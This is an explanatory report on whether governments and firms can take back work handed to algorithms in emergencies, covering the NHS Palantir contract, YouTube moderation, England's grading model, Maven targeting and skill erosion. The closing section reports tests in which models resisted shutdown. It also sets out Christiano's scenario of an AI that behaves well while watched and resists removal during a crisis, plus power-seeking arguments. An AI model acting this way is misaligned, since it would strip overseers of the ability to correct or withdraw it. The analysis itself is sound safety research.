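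The shortage of time was also avoidable. If choosing a supplier takes 18 months, the NHS needed to start by September 2025 to have a replacement ready to sign in March 2027, a date it had known since it signed the contract. NHS England gave much the same reason in January 2023, when it said it needed more time to run a tender. If the next search starts in October 2027, it would finish around March 2029, when the extension ends, leaving no time to move hospitals to a new system. The original contract allows two further one-year extensions, so a delay could keep Palantir in place until 2031.

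### How hard is it to leave?

Lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier costs so much that users stay even if they would prefer another. Mosley told MPs that the technical risk of lock-in was extremely low, because the NHS owns its data and code and can export both. The Cabinet Office had already left Foundry by closing a system that tracked goods crossing the border. Mosley understood that this went smoothly, though one MP had heard that Palantir resisted the closure. Mosley also accepted that a departing customer would have to replace the connections between Foundry and its other systems. The NHS has a great many such systems, which are old and incompatible.

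NHS England's *Contract explainer* lists short commitments among its safeguards against lock-in. The contract runs for three years, then needs renewing for two years, one year and one year. Short terms create chances to leave, but they can also make leaving look like a bad deal. Suppose Palantir charges £25 million a year, a rival would charge £20 million, and switching costs £30 million. Switching would save only £10 million over a two-year extension, so officials stay. Over seven years it would save £35 million, more than the cost of switching. Officials who consider each short extension separately could stay indefinitely with a supplier they should have left at the start.

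AI systems could make switching suppliers even harder. An NHS hospital can take its records and its code to another company, but if a supplier has adjusted its own model to a ministry's cases, the ministry may have no right to the result. A replacement with the same test scores may also make different mistakes, so the ministry has to repeat its checks. It may even have to replace two suppliers, as with the military targeting system Maven, which Palantir provides and which reportedly ran on Anthropic's model Claude. Staff who have lost the skill to do the work themselves can't fill in during the changeover. But AI is now good at writing and translating software, which should make it cheaper to rebuild the connections that tie a customer to its old system.

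AI companies can also afford to lobby. *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) reports that on the day of Frith's announcement, Palantir's chief lobbyist emailed MPs about how the company would use the two years to improve its position for future contracts. In 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, an American political fund with more than $100 million. Its main aim was to influence regulation, but a company that can help pay for elections is also well placed to defend a contract.

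### Would competitors end the programme?

Rival suppliers are the main counterweight to the company that holds the contract. A company that could win a £330 million contract has as much at stake as the current holder, and it can pay for lawyers and lobbyists and offer a lower price. The taxpayers in Olson's account have no such ally. Several companies sell AI models of similar ability, so a government that keeps its data portable should be able to find other bidders. But *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, found the government "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large technology companies.

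Competition between companies is much more likely to replace a supplier than to return authority to officials. Oracle and IBM wanted to run the NHS's platform, and neither had any reason to argue that the NHS should do without one. In April 2026, months before the decision on Palantir, the health minister Zubir Ahmed told MPs that the platform would remain an important part of patient care, and that the open question was who would supply it. If a ministry had given an AI system the job of allocating ventilators in an epidemic, rival companies would similarly compete to supply the next system, and none of them would profit from giving the job back to the ministry's officials.

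## What happened when algorithms were given authority in an emergency?

People took the authority back in two of the three closest precedents. YouTube let software remove videos without a human check when it sent its reviewers home in March 2020, and brought reviewers back about six months later. England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set students' grades that summer, and the government abandoned it four days after the first results came out. In the third, use of the American military's targeting system, Maven, has spread since the war with Iran began in February 2026, although the Pentagon has replaced the AI model inside it.

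### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube's software normally flags videos that may break its rules and sends most of them to human reviewers. Every quarter, the reviewers find that millions of these videos break no rules, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). In March 2020, lockdowns kept a review team of 10,000 people at home (Search Engine Journal). YouTube chose to let the software remove videos by itself and accept more mistakes, rather than remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check.

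YouTube removed about 11 million videos between April and June, more than twice as many as in the previous quarter. Removals more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, where the company had deliberately accepted lower accuracy. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and YouTube restored about 161,000 videos on appeal, up from about 41,000 (The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*). Uploaders won about half of their appeals, up from about a quarter.

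We can't tell from this how many removals were mistakes, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of them. The restored videos were about 1.5% of all those removed. If appeals had succeeded at the same rate for every removed video, about 5.5 million removals would have been wrong. The real number is probably between the number restored and 5.5 million. Spammers rarely appeal, but many people with legitimate videos don't either, and in a normal quarter reviewers would have cleared millions of the videos that the software flagged.

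YouTube took steps that limited the damage and made the change easier to reverse. It mostly didn't issue strikes, the warnings that can cost someone their channel, for videos no person had reviewed, and it assigned extra staff to appeals. By September it was bringing human moderators back, after the software had made what YouGov, citing the Financial Times, describes as "over-zealous" removals. Managers had decided how cautious the software should be and could change this without anyone's permission.

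YouTube says on its 2026 help pages that its software usually only flags a video for a trained reviewer, and that a person reviews every appeal. The software still removes spam and copies of banned videos on its own. This looks like a rollback, but it is the company's own description, and outsiders can't see how carefully reviewers check flagged videos.

Facebook and Twitter also relied more on automated filters during the pandemic. Automated moderation has since grown without an emergency. In 2025 TikTok was planning to cut hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain, and it reported that automation took down more than 85% of the posts removed for breaking its rules. The baseline problem applies here too, since companies might have automated this much anyway to save money.

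### Why did England drop its grading algorithm in four days?

The British government cancelled England's summer exams in March 2020. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers for the grade each student would probably have got and a ranking of the students in each subject. The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-levels (the exams that decide university places) graded A or A* from 25% to 38%. Ofqual therefore kept the rankings but replaced most of the grades with predictions based on each school's past results.

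For each school and subject, the model estimated the share of students who should get at least a given grade. In simplified form,

predicted share = H + r × (q − p),

where H is the share of the school's students who reached that grade in recent years. The correction, q − p, allows for a stronger or weaker group of students. Ofqual used national data to work out what share of this year's students would be expected to reach the grade, given their earlier exam results (q), and did the same for the school's previous students (p). The number r is the proportion of this year's students whose earlier results it had.

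Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of a school's recent chemistry students got at least an A. This year's students have better earlier results than those students had, so q is 30% and p is 25%. Ofqual has earlier results for everyone, so r is 1. The predicted share is 20% + (30% − 25%), or 25%. In a class of 20, the teacher's five top-ranked students get an A or better. The sixth gets a B at most, even if the teacher was sure she deserved an A.

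The model might predict a school's overall results fairly well and still be unfair to that student. It was also unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual accepted teachers' grades for groups of about five or fewer and gave them some weight in groups of up to about 15. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensives (ordinary state schools).

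Ofqual published the A-level grades on 13 August. About 39% of them, roughly 280,000 results, were lower than the teacher's grade, and about 3% were lower by two grades or more. Students protested outside the education ministry, and Conservative MPs complained to their own government. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave every student the higher of the two grades. They also dropped the model for GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, three days before those results were due.

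Ofqual could withdraw the algorithm's grades quickly because it already had a complete set of teachers' grades to replace them with. Students and schools could compare the two grades and see who had lost out. University places depended on the results, so ministers couldn't wait for an inquiry. Scotland had abandoned a similar scheme the week before, which made it hard to argue that there was no alternative.

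Withdrawal had a cost. The share of A and A* grades jumped to 38%, universities had to find room for more students, and the share didn't return to near its 2019 level until 2023. Teachers' grades were also not what England had used before the crisis. Teachers set the grades again in 2021, this time without an algorithm, and examiners went back to marking papers in 2022. So it took four days to take the decision away from the model, but two years to give it back to the people who had made it before the pandemic. (Ofqual still uses statistics to keep national standards steady from year to year, as it did before 2020, but a student's grade depends on her own paper.)

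### What did Maven decide in the war on Iran?

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers find and rank targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. Anthropic's model Claude was built into Maven at the time and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

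Commanders still decided what to strike, but 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. With twenty teams checking them around the clock, each team would have had about 29 minutes per target. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, so the checks may have been less rushed than that. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that officers have very little time to review what these systems give them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this kind of overload shifts real authority.

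On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media later reported 182. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. Human Rights Watch (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that officers at US Central Command created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

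Much of what went wrong could have happened without AI. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and written a note, but the analyst's tool wasn't connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s. The Decoder adds that it is unclear whether Central Command used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. The Pentagon had also sharply cut back an office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians (Michigan Public).

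Two of CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed warnings that the data on possible targets were badly out of date, because they were in a hurry to supply targets at the start of the war (Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*). The warnings appeared in the military's own software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If this is right, people had a warning on the screen and went ahead anyway, rather than blindly following a machine. Requiring a person to approve each decision is a weak safeguard if that person is mainly trying to be fast.

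AI may still have contributed. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly lists reliance on Palantir's system among the causes, along with old intelligence and the staff cuts (International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026)). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that false assumptions often cause civilian deaths and that AI can repeat such errors faster when it copies existing military work.

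The dispute is hard to settle because the Pentagon hasn't made the evidence public. Investigators reportedly submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon hadn't published them by late November. Cohen's sources said that leaders had also held off on ordering a standard intelligence review. They added that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the interviews, which might have helped others avoid the same mistake. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the standard review.

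### Did Maven's role shrink after the strike?

Maven's role grew. A Pentagon official told a conference that more than 100,000 people were using it by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

The war may not have caused this growth. The head of one American intelligence agency had already counted more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy for the military. Maven was in use before the war, so it is a less clear case of emergency delegation than the grading model. It is also too early to tell whether Maven's role will be rolled back, because fighting with Iran was still going on in November.

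### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon did remove one part of Maven, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use it for any lawful purpose. In early March 2026, days into the war, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the military got six months to phase Claude out. The Pentagon said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" (Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

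People who worked with the system expected that replacing it would take a long time. Reuters reported in March that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, because the company had used Anthropic's coding tool to create many of the workflows. One contractor's chief executive said certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, and developers stood to lose AI agents they had built.

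Palantir and the Pentagon changed the model much faster than that. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. In October Palantir's technology chief said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations (Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

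Both officials had reasons to describe the change as painless, since Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, and Palantir sells Maven. There seems to be no public figure for the total cost, which included staff time, rebuilt software and lost productivity. Still, Maven kept running during a war while its model supplier changed, which is evidence that a government can leave an AI supplier quickly. The change was easier because other companies were ready to step in. Scientific American reports that OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. The government also said in a lawsuit that it had used Grok to enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*).

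None of this returned work to people, apart from a few tasks in Excel. Anthropic had tried to limit how the Pentagon could use its model, and the Pentagon took back that control and gave the same work to other models. But it regained only partial control, because OpenAI later added limits on surveillance to its own agreement after criticism from staff and the public.

### Why were the videos and grades easier to take back?

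The table compares the cases on the points that seem to matter most.

| | YouTube's removals | England's exam grades | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work handed over | Removing videos without human review | Setting each student's grade | Finding and ranking targets |
| How long it lasted | About six months | Four days after publication | Began before the war and continues |
| Who could see mistakes | Uploaders | Students and schools | Mostly the military |
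| Human alternative | Reviewers waiting to return | Teachers' grades, already collected | Analysts working more slowly |
| Could a mistake be corrected? | Usually | Usually | No |
| Outcome by late 2026 | Mostly taken back | Taken back | Role has grown |

Visible victims helped in England, but visibility alone isn't enough. Students there knew what had lowered their grades, and their parents could complain to MPs who needed their votes. The children killed in Minab were on the news around the world, but they were foreigners whose families can't vote in American elections, and the public still can't tell how much Maven contributed to their deaths.

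Having a human alternative already in place probably mattered most in England, where officials could replace the algorithm's grades without doing any new work. YouTube had to wait until its reviewers could return safely, but they still knew the job. The military had a weaker alternative even before the war. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find anyone to do it.

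Rollback also seems more likely when a system has been in use for only a short time, though that time is short partly because of the rollback. The government withdrew England's model after four days, so it had little time to become part of other systems. The NHS, by contrast, spent years building its work around Palantir's data platform.

Three cases are too few to separate these explanations. YouTube and England had all the favourable conditions and Maven had few of them, so any one condition might explain the difference, or something else might. England's grades, for example, were a single batch of decisions, while a military at war needs new targets every day. These cases are also among the best known, so they may be unusual. If a council bought software in a panic in 2020 and never stopped using it, few people outside the council would have heard about it.

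There is also no evidence that any of these systems acted to keep its role. Ofqual's model was a formula, YouTube's software sorted videos, and nobody has reported that Claude resisted removal from Maven. But Reuters found Pentagon staff who were "slow-rolling" Claude's replacement because they were still using it to build workflows, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

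## Can an organisation take back work after its staff have lost the skill?

An organisation can usually take the work back, but relearning it may take years and is much easier if somebody elsewhere still knows how to do it. A Finnish accounting firm was still relearning one task two years after dropping the software that used to do it. There is less evidence that current AI causes skill erosion, the loss of people's ability to do a task after a machine has done it for them. The best-known study found that doctors did worse without AI within three months of starting to use it, but a larger follow-up found no clear loss after the AI was removed.

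### An accounting firm drops its software

A company that owns buildings or machinery spreads their cost over several years, which accountants call depreciation. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the figure it reports for tax, and an accountant has to track the difference from year to year. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm of nearly 1,000 employees that did this work for its clients. In 2008 the firm bought a program that calculated the depreciation and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 managers replaced it with a general accounting system because they wanted a single system. The new system could not do this work, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets, and they found that they no longer knew how to do it themselves.

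Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask why the balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had been recording the depreciation differences, because the old program had done it automatically and the accountants hadn't realised it needed doing. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the case, adds that the accountants had sent in requests for the new system, but they couldn't request a function they didn't know about. One accountant recalled that the people planning the system had left the function out as a "luxury feature".

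The researchers found the case by accident. They came to the firm in November 2016 to ask about automation in general, and three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling. By 2020 the team had done 25 interviews with 16 people, including managers at the company that sold the program. Only four of the 16 had lost the skill themselves, and nobody had tested them before or after, so the evidence is mostly what people remembered. Their accounts are consistent, and people are unlikely to misremember a client complaining about wrong figures. But firms rarely let outsiders study this kind of failure, and we can't judge from one case how common it is.

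Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the program arrived and had never learned the harder parts of the job.

### Why did nobody notice?

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with four feedback loops:

- In the mindfulness loop, people who do the work attentively get better at it, so it becomes less of a burden. This takes time.
- In the reliance loop, people hand the work to software, which makes it less of a burden at once.
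- In the individual skill-erosion loop, people who rely on software that never seems to fail stop paying attention. Their skill falls, the work would now be harder to do by hand, and they rely on the software even more.
- In the organisational skill-erosion loop, managers see good results and stop enforcing training, so staff pay still less attention.

This reading of the interviews is plausible, though nobody has measured how strong each loop is. The loops also explain why the loss stayed hidden. While the program worked, the accountants' reports were correct whether or not the accountants understood them. In an interview with Athow (2025), *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...*, Penttinen later said that the program was in a way "too perfect". *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI in software firms,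 where managers may take steady output as proof that the firm still has the ability behind it.

The firm did have safeguards. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened the explanations. One accountant had the job of following changes in the rules and teaching the others, but one of them often stopped listening during training because the program would take care of any new rule anyway. Managers encouraged outside training without requiring it, and they never tested anyone. When the managers dropped the program, the accountant responsible for the training left the firm.

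### How the firm relearned the work

The firm first paid consultants from the program's supplier to trace the errors and correct the tax reports. The accountants could still open old client files in an offline copy of the program, and worked backwards from its spreadsheets to see how it had reached its figures. They also studied tax law, asked colleagues in other departments and solved practice cases together. Managers now made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving, and the firm was again trying to automate some of the repetitive steps.

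There is no published figure for the cost. One accountant who had mostly done basic bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets, and the team leader called the period "excruciating".

The firm could recover because the knowledge still existed elsewhere, in the supplier's staff, the old files and the tax code. A government that drops an AI system after a quarrel with its supplier may not get help from the supplier's staff. It may also find the system's work harder to reconstruct, because a person could work out the accounting program's tax rules from a spreadsheet, but a large AI model usually has no such list of rules to copy.

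In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) calls what the accountants faced "capability debris", meaning the loss of human judgement and expertise that remains after an organisation withdraws an AI system. The term usefully distinguishes switching a system off from getting the work back, but the paper adds little evidence. Frimpong's main support is the accounting firm, whose program wasn't AI in the current sense. Frimpong also discusses a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, but concedes that there is no public record of how the tool affected Amazon's recruiters afterwards.

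### Navigating by the stars and remaking Fogbank

The US Navy recovered a lost skill fairly easily. In 1998, when satellite navigation was taking over, the Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. The Navy ended its remaining training in 2006. It began teaching ships' navigators again in 2011, and the academy restored the subject in 2015, largely because an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals. The academy's new lessons took only about three hours, enough to learn the principles but not to become good at it. The task was easy because the method was in textbooks and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it.

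Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76 nuclear warhead carried by submarines, was much harder to recover. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. In 2000 the government decided to extend the warhead's life and needed more. By then few records of the process survived, nearly everyone who understood it had retired or left, and the old plant was unusable. Engineers built a new plant and reconstructed the process, but the material it produced had problems. They eventually discovered that a modern cleaning step was removing an impurity from one of the ingredients. The original process had depended on that impurity, but the people who ran it in the 1980s hadn't known. Congress's auditors reported in 2009 that the trouble had cost $69 million and delayed the warheads by at least a year.

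Better records would have helped, but they couldn't have included something nobody knew. People stopped making Fogbank altogether rather than handing the work to a machine, so the case is evidence about how hard relearning can be, but not about how automation affects skill.

### Do doctors get worse after using AI?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could see how doctors who were getting used to AI performed without it.

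In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI. If the AI caused the whole fall, about one patient in 17 left with an adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found. The margin of error for the fall is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

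The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, also rose over the same period, from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. The detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, although these are too rare for us to conclude much from the study.

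*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in Norway, with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

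| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, while still using it on other days | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it arrived. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone. That would make rollback easier, because doctors can start looking carefully again much sooner than they can relearn what to look for.

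The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. They also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Sánchez (2026) seems right to conclude, in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that existing studies don't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

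### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to predict when skill erosion turns into dependence. Their model follows people's skill, H, and the share of tasks they hand to AI, D. Both run from 0 to 1. Skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first part is learning. People learn only from tasks they still do themselves (1 − D), and they learn faster if they already have some skill (H + ε). The small number ε lets someone with no skill start learning. The second part is forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks people hand over (D). The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, respectively.

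Delegation changes at the rate

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD<sup>2</sup>(1 − D),

where K is the AI's ability compared with an expert's. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K − H) and when others around them delegate. γ and δ set the strength of these two effects.

Under these assumptions, people who delegate get worse, which widens the AI's lead over them, so they delegate more. This means a better AI can leave people much less capable. In simulations of 100 people, average skill stayed above 0.8 as long as K was below 0.8, but settled at 0.59 when K was 0.85 and at 0.16 when K was 0.9. Park and colleagues therefore put the threshold for dependence at about 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 under other settings.

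Recovery is slower than loss because people with little skill learn slowly. Suppose, with invented figures, that α and β are both 0.1 a month and ε is 0.01. If people hand all their work to the AI, their skill falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in 22 months. If the organisation then removes the AI completely, they need about 43 months of practice to get back to 0.9.

Park and colleagues go further, claiming that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. That would be true only if people learned extremely slowly. With the figures above, even people who start from zero reach 0.9 in about 67 months, because learning speeds up as they improve. In the model, dependence lasts mainly because people keep using an AI that is better than they are, so a manager or government that can withdraw the AI can end the dependence.

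Park and colleagues' data don't test their model's most alarming results. For medicine, they took the forgetting rate from a single number, the fall in the Polish study, so the model was bound to match it. For pilots, they treat a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% loss of skill, which is a big assumption. They also fit the learning equation to school mathematics scores in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, using internet access as a proxy for delegation. The fit is good, but it doesn't test whether there is a threshold for AI, which they call a hypothesis. The model also treats someone who has lost a skill like someone who never had much of it, although psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that people usually relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it.

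### Are the lost skills worth having?

Some skills aren't worth paying to keep. Few people would pay accountants to practise long division in case their calculators fail. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" in their letter about the Polish study, which has the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A doctor who spends less effort spotting polyps may spend more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

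The accounting firm's team leader was also torn. He valued what his staff had relearned, but profit margins in outsourced accounting were thin, and he still favoured automation. Penttinen told Athow that it is hard to decide which skills to keep, because one that seems redundant now may be needed later.

To take work back, an organisation doesn't need every skill it once had. Officials who want to decide again which hospitals get ventilators can use ordinary software to calculate the allocation, but they need to know what a good allocation looks like and notice when a step is missing. The accountants had lost this knowledge. They had spreadsheets, but they didn't know that they should be recording the depreciation differences.

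AI may also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who first learned colonoscopy with AI detection did better in later examinations, though the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. How people use AI probably matters more than whether they use it. In an experiment that Park and colleagues cite, students who had been given unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower in a later exam without it than students who had never had access. There was no such gap for students given a version that offered hints but withheld answers. An organisation could use a similar tutor to retrain its staff, ideally while it still employs someone who can tell when the tutor is wrong.

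### Six months or seven years

A short emergency probably won't destroy a skill. YouTube's reviewers came back after about six months and England's examiners after two years without marking summer exams, and both groups still knew their jobs. In the model, people who handed over a task completely and forgot it at 1% a month, the rate Park and colleagues estimate for finding one's way without satellite navigation, would lose about 6% of the skill in six months and 57% in seven years, which is how long the accounting firm used its program. At the rate Park and colleagues estimate for pilots, they would lose only about 15% in seven years. These rates are rough, but people would have far less to relearn after a crisis that lasts months than after an arrangement that lasts years.

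Staff turnover may matter even more than forgetting. If a tenth of a ministry's staff leave each year, 95% of those who did the work by hand are still there after six months, but only 48% after seven years. Their replacements never did it by hand. The ministry may also have cut the posts, and a few experienced people can't do the work of a whole department.

Skills are therefore most at risk when nobody ends an emergency arrangement. Palantir's work for the NHS began with a three-month emergency contract in 2020, and in November 2026 ministers decided to keep the company until 2029. Many of the people who worked without its software may have left by then. An organisation that wants such work back after so long may have to train people who have never done it.

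## Would AI systems act to keep authority they were given in an emergency?

Some AI systems might act to keep emergency authority, but nobody seems to have reported one doing so outside a test. In tests, some models have resisted being shut down or replaced. Theorists have argued that staying in operation would serve most of the goals a capable system could have, but it is hard to tell from their arguments how often a system would act on that incentive. Researchers call a system influence-seeking if its behaviour tends to gain or keep influence, whatever its designers intended. Such a system would be a new kind of obstacle to taking authority back, in addition to the officials and suppliers who defend a programme.

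### Good behaviour while it pays

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how people could lose control of a whole society's automated systems. Only part of that argument is needed to explain how AI systems could keep authority that people had already given them.

Developers train an AI system by trying a huge number of variations and keeping those that score well. Once systems understand the world well enough, one that seeks influence would also score well, because doing the job well is a good way to get more influence. Developers therefore can't easily use scores to tell it apart from a system that does what they intended. Favouring systems that seem trustworthy doesn't solve the problem, because seeming trustworthy then becomes the best way to gain influence.

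Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence, but thinks it very plausibly would by default. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while its designers intended one specific goal. But training changes systems gradually, so it may teach them roughly the intended goal before they are sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve their scores.

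An influence-seeking system would keep behaving well as long as people could notice a failure and recover from it. But if people came to depend on many automated systems, they might be unable to recover when many of them failed together. The system would then gain more by keeping its influence through the breakdown than by cooperating. Christiano expects such a breakdown to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible.

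Suppose a health ministry wants to take ventilator allocation back from an influence-seeking AI system. In this example, whose figures are invented, the system values keeping the job at 1, handing it over quietly at 0.6 and getting caught resisting at 0, so it gains from resisting only if its chance of success is above 60%. In an ordinary month the chance might be 5%, so it would hand the job over. During a cyberattack that has also disabled the ministry's other systems, the chance might be 70%, so it would resist, even though its goals haven't changed.

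In Christiano's scenario the crisis comes after people have grown dependent on AI, but when officials give AI authority in an emergency, the crisis comes first. An influence-seeking system would have little reason to misbehave in that first emergency, while officials still remember how to do the work. The next emergency would be more dangerous if officials had never taken the authority back.

The years in between might not reveal the problem. Suppose officials estimate a 5% chance that their system is influence-seeking. Five years without a visible slip would lower that estimate to 3% if such a system slipped in one year out of ten, but would leave it at 5% if the system never slipped while officials could still respond.

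Christiano accepts that any precise version of this hypothetical scenario is very unlikely. It also requires a system that can understand its own situation and plan ahead, and England's exam-grading formula and YouTube's video filter could do neither.

### Do most goals favour staying in operation?

Christiano's argument relies partly on the claim that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives the usual reason, that power helps with almost any objective. For example, a system that has been switched off can't allocate ventilators, whether it was trying to save lives or to make its statistics look good.

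Carlsmith applies this only to systems that make plans and understand how gaining or losing power would affect them, and treats it as an empirical claim that could be false. Training might teach a system never to consider plans for holding on to power, even if it has other faults. Carlsmith's example is a system that should send electricity to two towns but, in certain storms, supplies only one. That could do a lot of harm, but the system isn't trying to hold on to power unless, for example, it resists when people try to remove it from the grid.

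Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a mathematical version of the claim. They measure the power of a position by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each final outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent has only one outcome, worth 0.5 on average. An agent that can choose the better of two outcomes gets 0.67 on average, and one that can choose the best of three gets 0.75.

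Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and settle in one of three other outcomes. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them. An agent that always chooses the outcome with the highest reward would stay on in the other 18, or 75%. If there were 99 other outcomes, it would stay on in 99% of the assignments.

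The proof assumes that the agent always finds the best course of action and can fully observe a world with a limited number of possible situations. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to many agents that don't choose perfectly. But both proofs count possible goals, and developers don't pick a system's goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

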